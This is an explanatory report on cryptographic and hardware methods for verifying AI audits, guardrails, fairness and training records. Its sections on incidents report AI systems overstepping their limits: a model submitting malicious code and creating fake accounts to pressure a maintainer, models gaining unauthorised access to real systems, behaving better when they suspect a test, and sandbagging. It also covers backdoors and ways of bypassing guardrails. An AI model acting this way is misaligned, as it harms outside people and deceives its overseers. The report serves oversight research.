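A company that wants to show that its AI model passed a safety test usually has two bad options. It can give an outside tester the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and risk a leak. Or it can run the test itself, but then the tester must hand over the questions, and the company could train the model on them or misreport the score. Several research teams propose running the test inside a TEE, so that neither side sees the other's secret and the chip signs the result.

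Even if the chip is genuine and nobody has stolen its key, the signature only shows that specific code, run on specific data with specific weights, gave a specific score. It doesn't show whether the system people actually use is safe, which is what a regulator usually wants to know.

### Laminator and the first signed scores

Google, Hugging Face and others publish *model cards*, short documents that list a model's intended use, training method and test results. Readers have to trust the company that the entries are accurate. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a TEE should produce the entries so that readers could check them.

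A short program called a *measurer* runs inside the TEE. It hashes the model and the test data, calculates the score, and has the chip sign all three:

hash(model), hash(test data), accuracy

Another attestation can cover a single answer:

hash(model), hash(input), hash(output)

The model's hash appears in both attestations, so a verifier can link them and conclude that the answer came from a model with the attested accuracy on that test.

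A measurer can check any property that a programmer can express in Python. People still have to certify that the measurer calculates what its name suggests and vouch for the test data. Duddu and colleagues state that attestation guarantees which computation took place, but not that it was correct. Suppose a company attests that it trained a model with differential privacy, a technique that limits what the model reveals about any one person in its training data. The attestation confirms that the training program ran, but the program may have a bug that leaks the data anyway.

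The scheme added at most 0.35% to the running time of whole tests. For single answers it added between 40% and nearly 4,000%, because the chip took about 30 milliseconds to sign and the smallest model answered in under one millisecond. The models were all tiny, the largest having 14.7 million parameters.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), and reports less than 11% overhead for common operations. The main difficulty was the training data, which is too big for protected memory. The program has to read records in random order from a disk that an adversary may control. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, using a type of hash whose combined result is the same whatever the order of the records.

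### Attestable Audits: from the test to the user's answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure around a signed score. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. Then:

1. If the model is too big for the TEE, the provider has another TEE *quantize* it, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The chip signs the hashes of both versions.
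2. The TEE for the audit starts up, creates an encryption key, and attests to the key and its own software. The provider and the auditor check this attestation.
3. The provider encrypts the model for that TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions.
4. The TEE runs the test in an isolated area, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the software. It outputs a single overall result.
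5. The chip signs the result together with the hashes of the model, test code and questions. The TEE publishes this statement in a log.
6. To serve users, a new TEE fetches the log entry and loads the provider's model. If the model's hash does not match, it stops.
7. Each user receives an answer with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE). The team used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They compared a quantized version of the model inside the TEE with the same version on ordinary processors and with the full model on a GPU.

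| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the four-core run without a TEE. By the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and a 200-word answer would take more than two minutes. Most of the slowdown comes from the lack of a GPU. The team expects a version that uses GPUs with TEE support, which they did not build, to cost as little as five times the ordinary price.

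A user who checks the attestation can conclude that the model with this hash got this result on the agreed test. The paper's abstract describes the user as interacting with a "compliant AI model", a stronger claim that follows only if a regulator has separately decided that the score amounts to compliance. The procedure does catch some honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model or mixing up two audit results.

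### Proof-of-Guardrail: evidence that a filter ran

A guardrail is a filter that checks an AI system's messages or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of developers who advertise a guardrail but don't run it. The paper focuses on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web search.

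A public program, the *wrapper*, contains the guardrail's code and passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through it. The chip measures the wrapper when it starts. The developer then loads the agent, which stays private and outside the measurement. For each response, the chip signs

measurement of the wrapper, hash(user's input, response)

A user can compile the public code, compare the measurements and check the hash. The check itself takes about five milliseconds.

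Jin and colleagues tried two guardrails on Amazon's TEE. Llama Guard 3 flags unsafe content, and Loki checks facts by searching the web. Running the agent and guardrails in the TEE took 25% to 38% longer than usual, plus a tenth of a second for each signature. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent. In 210 trials, the team tampered with the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response, and verification correctly failed every time.

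So a developer who skips the filter would have trouble hiding it. But in Jin and colleagues' own tests, the filter, Llama Guard, caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. They warn that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

They also warn that a malicious developer can look for ways around the guardrail, because it has to be public for users to check it. If the wrapper has a security flaw, the private agent might also bypass the guardrail from inside the TEE. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions, with no executable code.

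Their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram has a smaller gap. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new digital token, and the agent advises against it. In this version the chip signs only the response, so the attestation does not show which question the agent was answering.

### KNOX: a signed record of what an agent did

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before release, but does not specify what technology they should use. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a sandbox for agents that runs inside a TEE.

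One language model, the planner, reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it should require, in order. The system derives a policy from this plan, and the chip signs it. A second model, the executor, then carries out the task. Before each action, a monitor applies whichever of four checks are relevant:

- **Plan:** the tool call must exactly match the next one in the plan.
- **System calls:** the action may ask the operating system only for what the planned tools need.
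- **Law:** if the action discloses personal data, another language model judges whether it complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the US law on health data.
- **Stopping:** the agent must stop at a time or resource limit, or when the user interrupts it.

The monitor records every action and verdict in an *attested execution graph*. If *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i* and H is a hash function, each entry extends a running total:

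*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ)

Changing, removing or reordering an entry changes the final total. The chip signs that total together with a hash of the graph's shape, which records how the work branched between agents. One signature therefore covers the whole run, and regulators in several countries can each check it offline.

The team tested KNOX on 400 simulated cases involving 40 applications, such as Gmail and Slack, with three open models as executors. The tools returned placeholder replies. The plan and stopping checks made no errors. The legal check stopped every unlawful disclosure by two of the executors but only 81.8% by the third, Google's Gemma 3. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. The paper's summary that the monitor "prevents any deviation across all models and workloads" is therefore too strong. The checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time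 of agents already inside a TEE.

A valid record shows that the monitor applied these checks to these actions and reached these verdicts, but the agent may still have violated the GDPR, because a language model judged compliance and could be wrong. Duddu, Caulfield and He acknowledge this and suggest that regulators test that model separately.

The planner needs scrutiny too. The monitor checks that the executor follows the plan, but apart from the legal check on disclosures, nothing checks whether the plan itself is harmless. The threat model assumes that both models are standard and come from trusted public sources, and that an attacker can tamper only with what the agent reads, such as a web page. A regulator examining a company's new private model could not make these assumptions.

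### Does the test measure the risk?

Signing the result of a weak test does not make the test stronger. For example, the benchmarks in the Attestable Audits prototype reveal little about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Schnabl and colleagues chose them to show that the procedure works, and expect that larger collections of tests could run the same way with more engineering.

Scores also vary from run to run. The three runs of the quantized model differed only in their hardware set-up, yet the rate of toxic answers ranged from 1.7% to 2.4%. The team attributes the smaller differences between these runs to randomness in how the model chooses words. Under a legal limit of 2%, the run inside the TEE would have failed and the other two would have passed. A regulator should therefore ask for several runs and all their results. The auditor can help because it has to supply the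 questions each time a new TEE starts, so it knows how many audits took place.

Keeping the questions secret stops the provider from training the model on them, but the public sees only a hash and cannot judge whether the questions were any good. Outsiders have to rely on the auditor and the regulator, who have seen the questions. Laminator deals with the same problem by adding certificates from organisations that vouch for the data.

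Jin and colleagues would reply, fairly, that they set out only to prove that a filter ran, which is a separate problem from making the filter better. They want researchers to establish which guardrails count as best practice, because few users could judge a guardrail from its code.

### Is the deployed model the tested one?

Attestable Audits handles this better than Proof-of-Guardrail or KNOX. The TEE that serves users will not load a model whose hash differs from the audited one, so even a small update requires a new audit. This protects only people who use that service and check its attestations. No attestation can rule out that another copy of the model is running elsewhere without the safeguards.

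The provider may audit a smaller, quantized version of the model and deploy the full one, using the signed hashes to show that one came from the other. The hashes do not establish that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the full model answered 58.9% of the knowledge questions correctly and the quantized one 51.4%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. In a test for dangerous abilities, a gap in that direction could mean that the audit understates what the deployed model can do.

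Schnabl and colleagues blame the limits of Amazon's TEE and say that a GPU with TEE support could run the full Llama model. Models too large for a single GPU, including the most capable ones, would still need some preparation.

Proof-of-Guardrail, by contrast, lets developers change their agents whenever they like without repeating an audit. Jin and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means the attestation doesn't identify which agent produced the response.

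Testers sometimes change the system on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes with its general releases, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A signed result from that test could have had the right hash for the weights and still described a different system from the one customers use. A regulator needs to know which filters were on, as well as which model was tested.

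### Tools and settings outside the measurement

Proof-of-Guardrail's measurement leaves out two of the most important components of its prototype, the agent's underlying model (GPT-5.1) and the Llama Guard model. Both ran on outside companies' servers, and the TEE held only the code that sent them requests. Jin and colleagues point out that anyone can read the public code to see which services it contacts, that the wrapper can confirm it has reached the genuine service, and that verifiers can decide whether to trust that service. This helps, but confirming that the right company answered does not establish which model the company ran.

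An agent's tool can make requests to the operating system (system calls) that KNOX's monitor never sees, so KNOX also installs filters in the operating system, with new settings for each task. In a test with 100 unauthorised system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74 and the filters caught the rest. But Intel's attestation report covers the software that the machine started with, and Duddu, Caulfield and He concede that the report alone cannot show that the filters were in place. They suggest a fix but leave it for future work.

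The same paper later states that a verifier can confirm that the operating system enforced the policy. At present, the verifier has to infer this from the software measured at launch and trust that that software installed the filters correctly.

A test's setup can also contradict the instructions given to the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

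If a TEE had run those tests and signed the hash of the instructions, the hash would have been valid, but the sentence about internet access would still have been false. Attestation would have helped only if the measured software had controlled the connection. KNOX's filters could do this by blocking network requests that a task does not need, as its designers propose.

### Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in use?

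In the July 2026 test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

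UK AISI later replayed the scenario in simulation with other models. In October, its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from this awareness.

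If training made the newer models safer, their good results should carry over to ordinary use, at least in similar situations, but if they behaved better because they recognised a test, the results may not carry over at all. The code, data, weights, signed score and attestation could be identical in both cases.

A TEE could record and sign the model's reasoning, but reading it might not settle this for an auditor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report from AISI (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but gave invalid justifications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies.

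Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A pass by a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret, and a regulator would be unwise to treat it as strong evidence of safety.

Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in tests as one of the problems with current audits. Their procedure does not detect this, because the model has to read the questions and may recognise them as a test. Keeping the questions secret gives some protection, since a provider cannot train a model on questions it has never seen.

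The attestations that users receive with their answers may be more useful. A user who gets a harmful answer can show it to a regulator, along with evidence that the audited model produced it, so the provider cannot plausibly blame another model. The regulator could then compare the signed test score with what the model does in practice. This works only if users notice the harm and are willing to disclose their conversations, and people who asked for something dangerous are unlikely to report that they received it.

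## Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

A signed test score is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it, and a company that owns the chip may be able to forge the signature. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because its guarantee does not depend on the hardware. The company can compute the proof on any machine, and anyone can check it with ordinary software. Researchers have built prototypes that prove facts about credit-scoring models, most of them small. But the proofs are about numbers the company has cryptographically committed to, and a regulator has to find out separately where those numbers came from.

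### From a calculation to a proof

Suppose a bank wants to prove that its secret model approves two groups of applicants at similar rates:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a table of applicants. It can no longer change either.
2. It writes the calculation as equations that use only addition and multiplication. If *a*ᵢ is the model's decision on applicant *i*, the equation *a*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − 1) = 0 forces it to be 0 (refused) or 1 (approved). Other equations tie each *a*ᵢ to the weights and the applicant's details, and a final one adds up the approvals.
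3. The bank's software produces a proof that the bank knows weights and data that match the commitments and satisfy every equation.
4. The regulator's software checks the proof against the commitments and the published totals.

Cryptographers call the set of equations a *circuit*. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are awkward to write as equations. For these steps, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

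Circuits work with whole numbers, so the bank also has to round the model's weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) warns that rounding can change results by up to one part in a thousand. The proof then applies to the rounded model, and someone has to check that the difference is too small to matter legally.

A zero-knowledge proof must be sound, meaning that false statements are practically impossible to prove. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists two other properties it needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of any true statement. Zero knowledge means that even a dishonest verifier learns only that the statement is true.

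A proof about a table of invented applicants can have all three.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

Soundness comes from asking the prover random questions. The software turns the equations into polynomials in such a way that the equations hold only if two polynomials are identical. The verifier then picks a random point and compares the two values there. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier chooses among *p* points,

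chance that a false claim survives ≤ *d* / *p*

If the polynomials have a degree of about a million (2^20) and the verifier picks a random point from 2^128 possibilities, the chance that a false claim passes the check is at most about 2^−108. Real systems run a series of such checks, and commitments stop the prover from changing a polynomial after seeing the point.

A conversation like this convinces only the verifier who takes part, because anyone reading the transcript later might suspect the two sides agreed on the questions beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir method, published in 1986, removes the conversation by having the prover hash everything it has committed to so far and use the hash as the next question. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains that programmers often use hash functions this way when good randomness is hard to get.

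Changing a commitment also changes the question, so the prover cannot pick a convenient question and then make a commitment to fit it. The prover can still try as many new commitments as it likes, which is one reason each attempt must have such a small chance of success. The proof is a single file that a regulator can check months later.

### A thousand loan decisions

Suppose the bank commits to 1,000 decisions, 500 about men and 500 about women. The model approved 300 of the men (60%) and 290 of the women (58%), and the law allows a gap of five percentage points. The bank can prove that the gap is exactly two points without revealing anything about any individual applicant.

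Suppose the bank received 20,000 applications that year and its model approved 60% of the men but only 45% of the women. If the bank chose the 1,000 rows itself, it could choose rows with a two-point gap, and the proof would still be valid. The proof would also be valid if staff had recorded applicants' incomes wrongly.

Choosing the rows at random prevents this kind of selection but leaves sampling error. The standard error of the gap is

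√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 500) ≈ 0.031

so the 95% range is roughly two points plus or minus six. A true gap of eight points would be compatible with the sample, even though the law allows only five. The regulator needs a larger sample to narrow that range, because a stronger proof would not help.

### Real mortgage data and the choice of rows

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) discusses the origin of the data in the most detail. The system is named after SR 11-7, Federal Reserve guidance on how US banks should manage the risks of the models they use. The prototype uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with four inputs: income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan relative to the property's value.

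The team trained the model on real US mortgage applications from 2022. They then committed to 32,768 applications held back from training and proved how many white and nonwhite applicants it would approve. They split the applications into 32 batches, each of which took at most four seconds to prove. Checking all 32 proofs took under two seconds.

The published counts gave a gap of 6.24 percentage points, compared with 6.53 points across all 102,477 held-out applications. The model therefore fails the team's illustrative five-point limit. Uddin and colleagues consider exposing such failures the system's main purpose.

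They also simulated how often a regulator would catch a model whose true gap was seven points, two above the limit. The statistical test flagged the model 88.7% of the time with 32,768 rows, but only 12.8% of the time with 1,024 rows.

In the full design, an examiner issues a random number that determines which rows the bank must use. Uddin and colleagues noticed that a bank could still remove awkward applications from the pool before the number arrives. They propose that banks commit to the whole pool when they file the mortgage reports that the law already requires. They would also take the random number from a public source on a schedule fixed in advance, because an examiner who could choose the moment might wait for a number that favoured a particular bank.

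The prototype has none of this and uses a fixed number and a file on the researchers' own computer. Even the full design would rely on the bank's filings being accurate.

Data cleaning mattered more than sampling. One batch repeatedly failed to finish, and Uddin and colleagues traced the failure to a single application whose loan-to-value figure was about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably a placeholder code. They fixed this by limiting extreme values in all four inputs, and the true gap fell from 9.11 points to 6.53. They say the one row had distorted the fitted model, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the row came from the data held back from training. They have not yet tested whether the cleaning distorts the measure of fairness.

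A bank could prove either gap, so whoever approves the cleaning rule has considerable influence over the result.

The prototype also reveals more than the team's privacy estimate allows for. The estimate assumes that each test discloses one bit, pass or fail, but the prototype publishes the counts for both groups in every batch. The extra disclosure is probably harmless with batches of 1,024 people.

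### Proving fairness without a table of applicants

Yadav and colleagues avoid the choice of rows by giving each customer a personal certificate. If *x*\* is the customer's data and *f* is the model, the certificate is a number *ε* such that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*) for every *x* within distance *ε* of *x*\*

The distance ignores sensitive details such as sex, so changing the customer's sex would not change the decision, even if their other details also changed slightly. The proof shows that the model's true *ε* is at least the certified number.

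The tested networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes to produce on average and took up 43.5 kilobytes.

The certificate covers one person, and it does not rule out a common kind of discrimination. A model that ignores sex can still treat women worse by relying on something correlated with sex, such as occupation, and it could receive excellent certificates while doing so.

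Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, look at whole groups. They want to limit the gap between the groups' approval rates, using only the model's weights and summary statistics about the applicants. For a logistic regression with weights *w*, they show that

gap ≤ ¼ |*w* · *δ*| + ½ (|*w*| · *m*)

Here, for each input, *δ* lists the difference between the two groups' averages, and *m* lists the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average. The right-hand side is the model's "fairness score", which the owner proves. For a neural network, a similar calculation proceeds layer by layer.

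This approach is fast because the owner does not have to prove individual decisions. It took 343 seconds on a laptop for a network with 47 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for an earlier method on a slightly smaller model.

Unfortunately, the score is a very loose limit. A gap between two approval rates cannot exceed 1, but every score in the team's tests did. Some results for neural networks show how little the number means by itself:

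| Dataset and model | Actual gap | Proved score |
|---|---|---|
| Income data, second model | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Income data, third model | 0.007 | 54.79 |
| German credit, third model | 0.014 | 301.22 |
| Reoffending data, first model | 0.249 | 172.99 |

The two income models have almost the same score, although one gap is more than ten times the other. The German credit model is much fairer than the reoffending model but scores worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose and present the score as an indicator for comparing models with the same structure and input statistics. Their abstract goes further and describes convincing the public that a model "is fair".

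The paper suggests taking the summary statistics from the Census Bureau, though its experiments used statistics calculated from the test datasets. A bank's applicants may differ from the census population. The alternative is to calculate the statistics from a private dataset and prove that calculation too, but then somebody has to vouch for the dataset.

### The committed model and the model in use

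Scaramuzza and colleagues designed ZKMLOps to organise audits under laws such as the EU AI Act. In their main example, a financial institution proves that an approved model produced a particular credit score from an approved input. The proof covers a hash of the compiled model, a commitment to the set of approved inputs, and the output.

If the proof is valid, the workflow returns "compliant", which overstates what the institution has proved. The researchers themselves say that the auditor still has to find out where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches the legal requirement, and whether the institution uses the committed model in its business.

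Scaramuzza and colleagues use the term "deployment integrity gap" for the possibility that a company runs a different model from the one it committed to. They mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a real case of software that behaved differently during testing.

With small models, customers could close the gap by demanding a proof with every decision. FairProof is designed to supply one, and Zhang and colleagues expect their system to work alongside something similar. These proofs help only if they all refer to the same public commitment, which is where the prototypes are weakest. Yadav and colleagues treat implementing commitments as out of scope.

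ZK-SR117 has no separate commitment to the model's weights. An examiner can confirm that a proof matches a particular verification key but cannot independently check which weights the key came from. The key does detect a change of model. When the team retrained their model, the old proof failed against the new key.

### How large a model can be

The prototypes prove quite different things, so their times are not directly comparable:

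| System | Largest model tested | Proving time | What a valid proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps | 3.5 million parameters | 7.8 seconds | This model gave this output for an approved input |
| ZK-SR117 | Four-input logistic regression | About 2 minutes in total | The model approves these numbers of people in the committed rows |
| FairProof | Two small hidden layers | 1.17 minutes on German credit data | This person's decision is stable to at least distance *ε* |
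| FairZK | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | These weights and statistics give this score |

The ZKMLOps proving times are a poor guide to larger models. Proving took almost exactly as long for a model with 415,000 parameters as for one with 3.5 million, because the software padded every circuit in that series to the same size.

Language models are much bigger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of an existing system, zkLLM, on Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The paper also proposes a faster method. The company commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof reveals some of the model's weights.

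*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, which reduces the memory needed. Its worked example is GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs about training rather than answers, reports a time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test. Committing to the weights takes additional time.

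Spending six minutes to prove each answer is impractical for a chatbot, but a regulator could demand proofs for a random sample. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested this with a 110-parameter model and found that proving one decision in a thousand cut the average overhead per decision from about 600 milliseconds to 1.5 milliseconds. The company records the other decisions in a chain of hashes, which prevents later changes but does not show that the approved model made those decisions.

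### Can someone prove a false statement?

Soundness applies to the circuit as written, which may differ from the calculation its author intended. ZK-SR117's first design summed all the rows in one step, and the total exceeded the range of numbers the circuit could handle. On 8,192 real applications, the average error was 97.9%, and a valid proof would have certified the wrong figure.

A missing equation is more dangerous because a dishonest prover can exploit it. FairZK's score depends on the largest of several numbers that the owner supplies for each layer. If these numbers were only checked one by one, an owner could repeat a small number and leave out the largest, so Zhang and colleagues added a condition that forces the owner to supply the complete set. They proved that the results are then close to the true values.

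Programmers can also make mistakes with Fiat–Shamir. The hash that generates the questions must cover the complete public claim as well as the prover's commitments, since otherwise the questions do not fully depend on what the prover is claiming. OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* reports that false statements could pass in six proof systems because they did not always hash the whole claim. ZKMLOps requires each proof to cover the full set of public inputs, which also prevents a company from presenting an old proof as new.

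A theoretical result from 2025 raises doubts about Fiat–Shamir even when programmers implement it correctly. Security proofs for the method usually treat the hash function as if it were perfectly random. Cryptographers already knew of artificial protocols, designed to fail, that are secure under this assumption but insecure with any real hash function (Fenzi, 2026, *How to prove more false statements*). In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the problem extends to a natural class of protocols.

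Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Quanta Magazine calls it a glaring security issue. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering describes the weaknesses as theoretical, although the research paper's title uses the phrase "practical attacks". In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier on Security expects no real-world breaks because the situations are still highly contrived, but says the result rules out a general proof that the method is secure.

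For compliance, it probably matters who writes the calculation. There is little room for a contrived circuit if the regulator specifies a simple count of approvals, but more reason to worry if the regulator accepts a complicated circuit from the company under audit.

### The trust required, compared with a TEE

A TEE requires the regulator to trust the chip's maker and whoever holds the machine. A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on a secret inside a chip, so even years of private access to the hardware would not help a company forge one. This is an advantage when the company under inspection owns the data centre. Outsiders can also read the software that builds and checks the proof.

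The regulator still has to trust the proving software, which Scaramuzza and colleagues treat as trusted code. They say that proofs relocate trust rather than remove it. The proof systems they tested also need a one-time setup that uses secret random values. Anyone who kept those values could prove false statements, so the setup should be a public ceremony with many participants. The underlying security proofs can also contain errors, as the one for the OCB2 encryption mode did.

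The systems behind ZKMLOps rely on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk because an audit's results matter for only five to ten years, and they expect such a computer to take longer than that to arrive. Their reasoning leaves out weaknesses that AI might find, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

TEEs add far less computing time than zero-knowledge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite older tests in which a TEE made image models at most 2.13 times slower. Their own 110-parameter model takes about five millionths of a second to run and more than half a second to prove, roughly 100,000 times as long. Uddin and colleagues agree that TEEs are faster and simpler to deploy, and they treat the choice between the two as a policy question for regulators.

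A proof could be combined with an attestation, so that the proof shows that a committed model has some property and the attestation shows that the company's servers run that model. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend this as one way to close the deployment gap. But the regulator would then depend again on the chip's maker and the machine's holder, at least for the claim about which model customers are using.

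## Records offered as proof of how a model was trained

A test score or a fairness proof describes a finished model. An overseer may also need to know how much computing the training took, what data went into it, and whether the declared training run produced the declared model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a developer can hide a model's abilities from outside testers. An auditor who knows that the model was trained on texts about hacking at least knows to look for hacking abilities.

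Shavit (2023) says in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that harmful and beneficial training use the same hardware and look much alike from outside. A government that cannot tell them apart may restrict both. The total compute used in training is also a rough guide to what a model can do, so a rule might limit that compute.

Developers could simply report all this, but they could also lie. Researchers have therefore looked for records that would be hard to invent.

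### Proof-of-learning

Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of data, works out how the model's error on it depends on each weight (the gradient), and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed logging this process. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, and to check work that a developer had farmed out to untrusted computers. The log contains:

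- a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps
- the data used in each batch, in order, with a cryptographic fingerprint of it
- settings such as the learning rate

To check the log, a verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment passes if

distance(repeated weights, logged weights) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because long calculations on graphics processors can give slightly different results each time. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training, so the verifier repeats only the few segments where the weights changed most.

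Jia and colleagues stated their security requirement as an inequality between average costs:

cost of honest training ≤ cost of faking a record by any other means

A valid log was supposed to show that its owner had done at least as much computation as training requires. The team assumed that a forger would have the finished model and all the data, but not the random choices made during training. They argued that working backwards from a finished model takes at least as much computation as training it. They also examined several other forging strategies, but had no proof that covered every possible one.

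### The tolerance that gave way

Two studies refuted the claim for the published scheme. The first, by another research group in 2022, reported fakes that took less computation than training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found those results either impossible to reproduce or easy to block by changing the verifier's settings. It then demonstrated fakes that passed under a range of settings and took far less computation still. All seven designers of the original scheme co-wrote this second study, which was published in final form in 2023.

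The assumption that failed in practice was about the tolerance, δ. A verifier must set δ high enough to accept honest developers without leaving room for dishonest ones. That requires an accurate account of how small hardware differences grow during training, which nobody has.

Fang and colleagues also found a gap in the theory. The claim about how much computation it takes to fake a model's training history assumes that having the finished model does not reduce that amount. Whether this is true is an open problem in the mathematics of training. The gap alone had not led to practical fakes, but it means that choosing a better δ would not be enough to prove the scheme secure. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version that resists faking as future work.

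*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a more ambitious use for the scheme. A public trust would supply training data, and the paper suggested proof-of-learning as a way to verify that a developer had used no other dataset. It recognised that developers might submit fake proofs and left the trust to design checks against them. But the original claim for proof-of-learning was only that faking a proof would cost at least as much as an honest training run, and a developer might willingly pay more than that to hide a private dataset.

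### Tying a model to its data

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they called *proof-of-training-data*. The verifier should reject a false account of the training data even if the developer uses more resources to produce that account than to train the model.

Their main safeguard is to take the order of the data out of the developer's hands. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes those results together with a random number *r*:

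seed = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*d*ₙ) ‖ *r*)

The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing a single character in one document produces an unrelated order, so a developer cannot easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The verifier also needs a cheap way to tell whether the checkpoints match the declared order. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. They measured this for each item as

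memorisation = average error on held-back data − error on this item

The value tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item. A verifier can therefore test every checkpoint against a 1% sample of the data, using about 1.3% of the compute needed for training, and rerun only the segments that look suspicious. The effect appeared in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and was clearer in larger models of up to a billion parameters, though it weakened towards the end of training.

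If the tests pass, the verifier has good statistical evidence that most of the declared data went into this model. Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because nobody can test for memorisation of a document they don't know about. Repeating the right segment of training would expose it, but a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected. The method therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A developer can plant one with only a few items of data, according to research cited in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026).

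Choi and colleagues say that their method is not provably robust. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model's behaviour generates the data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. The verifier also has to see the developer's weights and data, or at least test them in a facility that both sides trust.

### Repeating a run exactly

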